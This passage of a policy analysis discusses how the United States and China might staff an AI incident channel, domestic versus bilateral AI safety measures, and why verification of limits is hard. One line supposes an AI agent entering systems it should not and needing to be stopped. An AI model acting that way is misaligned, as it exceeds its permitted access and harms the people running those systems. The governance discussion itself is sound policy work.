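The incident channel fits that description so far. Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials on 20 September, and the next day Beijing had not said whether it accepted. By 25 September it was in the summit text. Two months later neither government had announced an office to run it. The presidents approved the wording within days, but however well Trump and Xi get on, someone now has to define an incident, hire staff for the night shift and decide what they may say.

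This is not yet strong evidence, because the cyber hotline also took many months and half-hearted governments are slow to appoint people too. Watching what each government does at home can help separate the explanations. Washington has made a political choice if it gives an agency the power to collect incident reports and then refuses to share any, but it has an institutional problem if it wants to warn Beijing and learns of incidents only from news reports. The United States is closer to the second position today, while China is harder to judge from outside.

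Agencies matter most for the incident channel because leaders may not have time to decide. Trump and Xi could reduce that problem by approving in advance a short list of facts that duty officers may pass on, such as which systems an AI agent has entered and how to stop it. They would have to do this only once, although either could withdraw approval. Regular use would also keep the people at each end in practice, which is why Elmgren and Koh want frequent exchanges outside emergencies. The maritime talks on which Godek and Elmgren base their plan have been interrupted more than once since 1998, but each time officers had a procedure and a list of subjects to return to.

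The political explanation accounts more convincingly for why talks end, and the institutional one for why so little happens while they last. Each also fits some of the four measures better than others. Middle-ranking engineers could keep exchanging test methods for years if nobody at the top objected. The military promise depends almost entirely on the two leaders until they agree on what it means, and then on their staffs.

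### What each government can do alone

Sheehan expects domestic measures to matter more than bilateral promises for now. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt his idea of "parallel" action, in which each government does what it thinks sensible and tells the other about it. At the October discussion, James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, similarly preferred standards, principles and guidelines to arms control, because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it.

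The table supports this view. Eight of its sixteen steps have no agency to carry them out or no matching agency in the other country, and six of those gaps are mainly domestic problems. Congress could require American companies to report serious incidents, protect their models from theft and pass certain tests. It could also let an agency take a dangerous model offline. China could extend the CAC's tests to biological weapons and to models that companies use only internally. Neither government needs the other's consent for these changes. Only staffing the incident channel and explaining military orders clearly require both governments.

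Domestic action would also make later promises more believable. Washington cannot reliably report incidents today, so an American negotiator's offer to do so would have little value until a reporting law is in place.

But even under Sheehan's approach, a government acting in parallel may hesitate to slow its own companies if it thinks the other will use the time to catch up. R Street has the same worry about volunteering for limits. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, wants agreements that would constrain China's development of AI in return for modest constraints on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander reject this as an arms-control bargain that requires more trust than the two governments have. Such a bargain would also need inspectors who could tell whether a laboratory in the other country was keeping to the limits, and neither government has an agency with that job.
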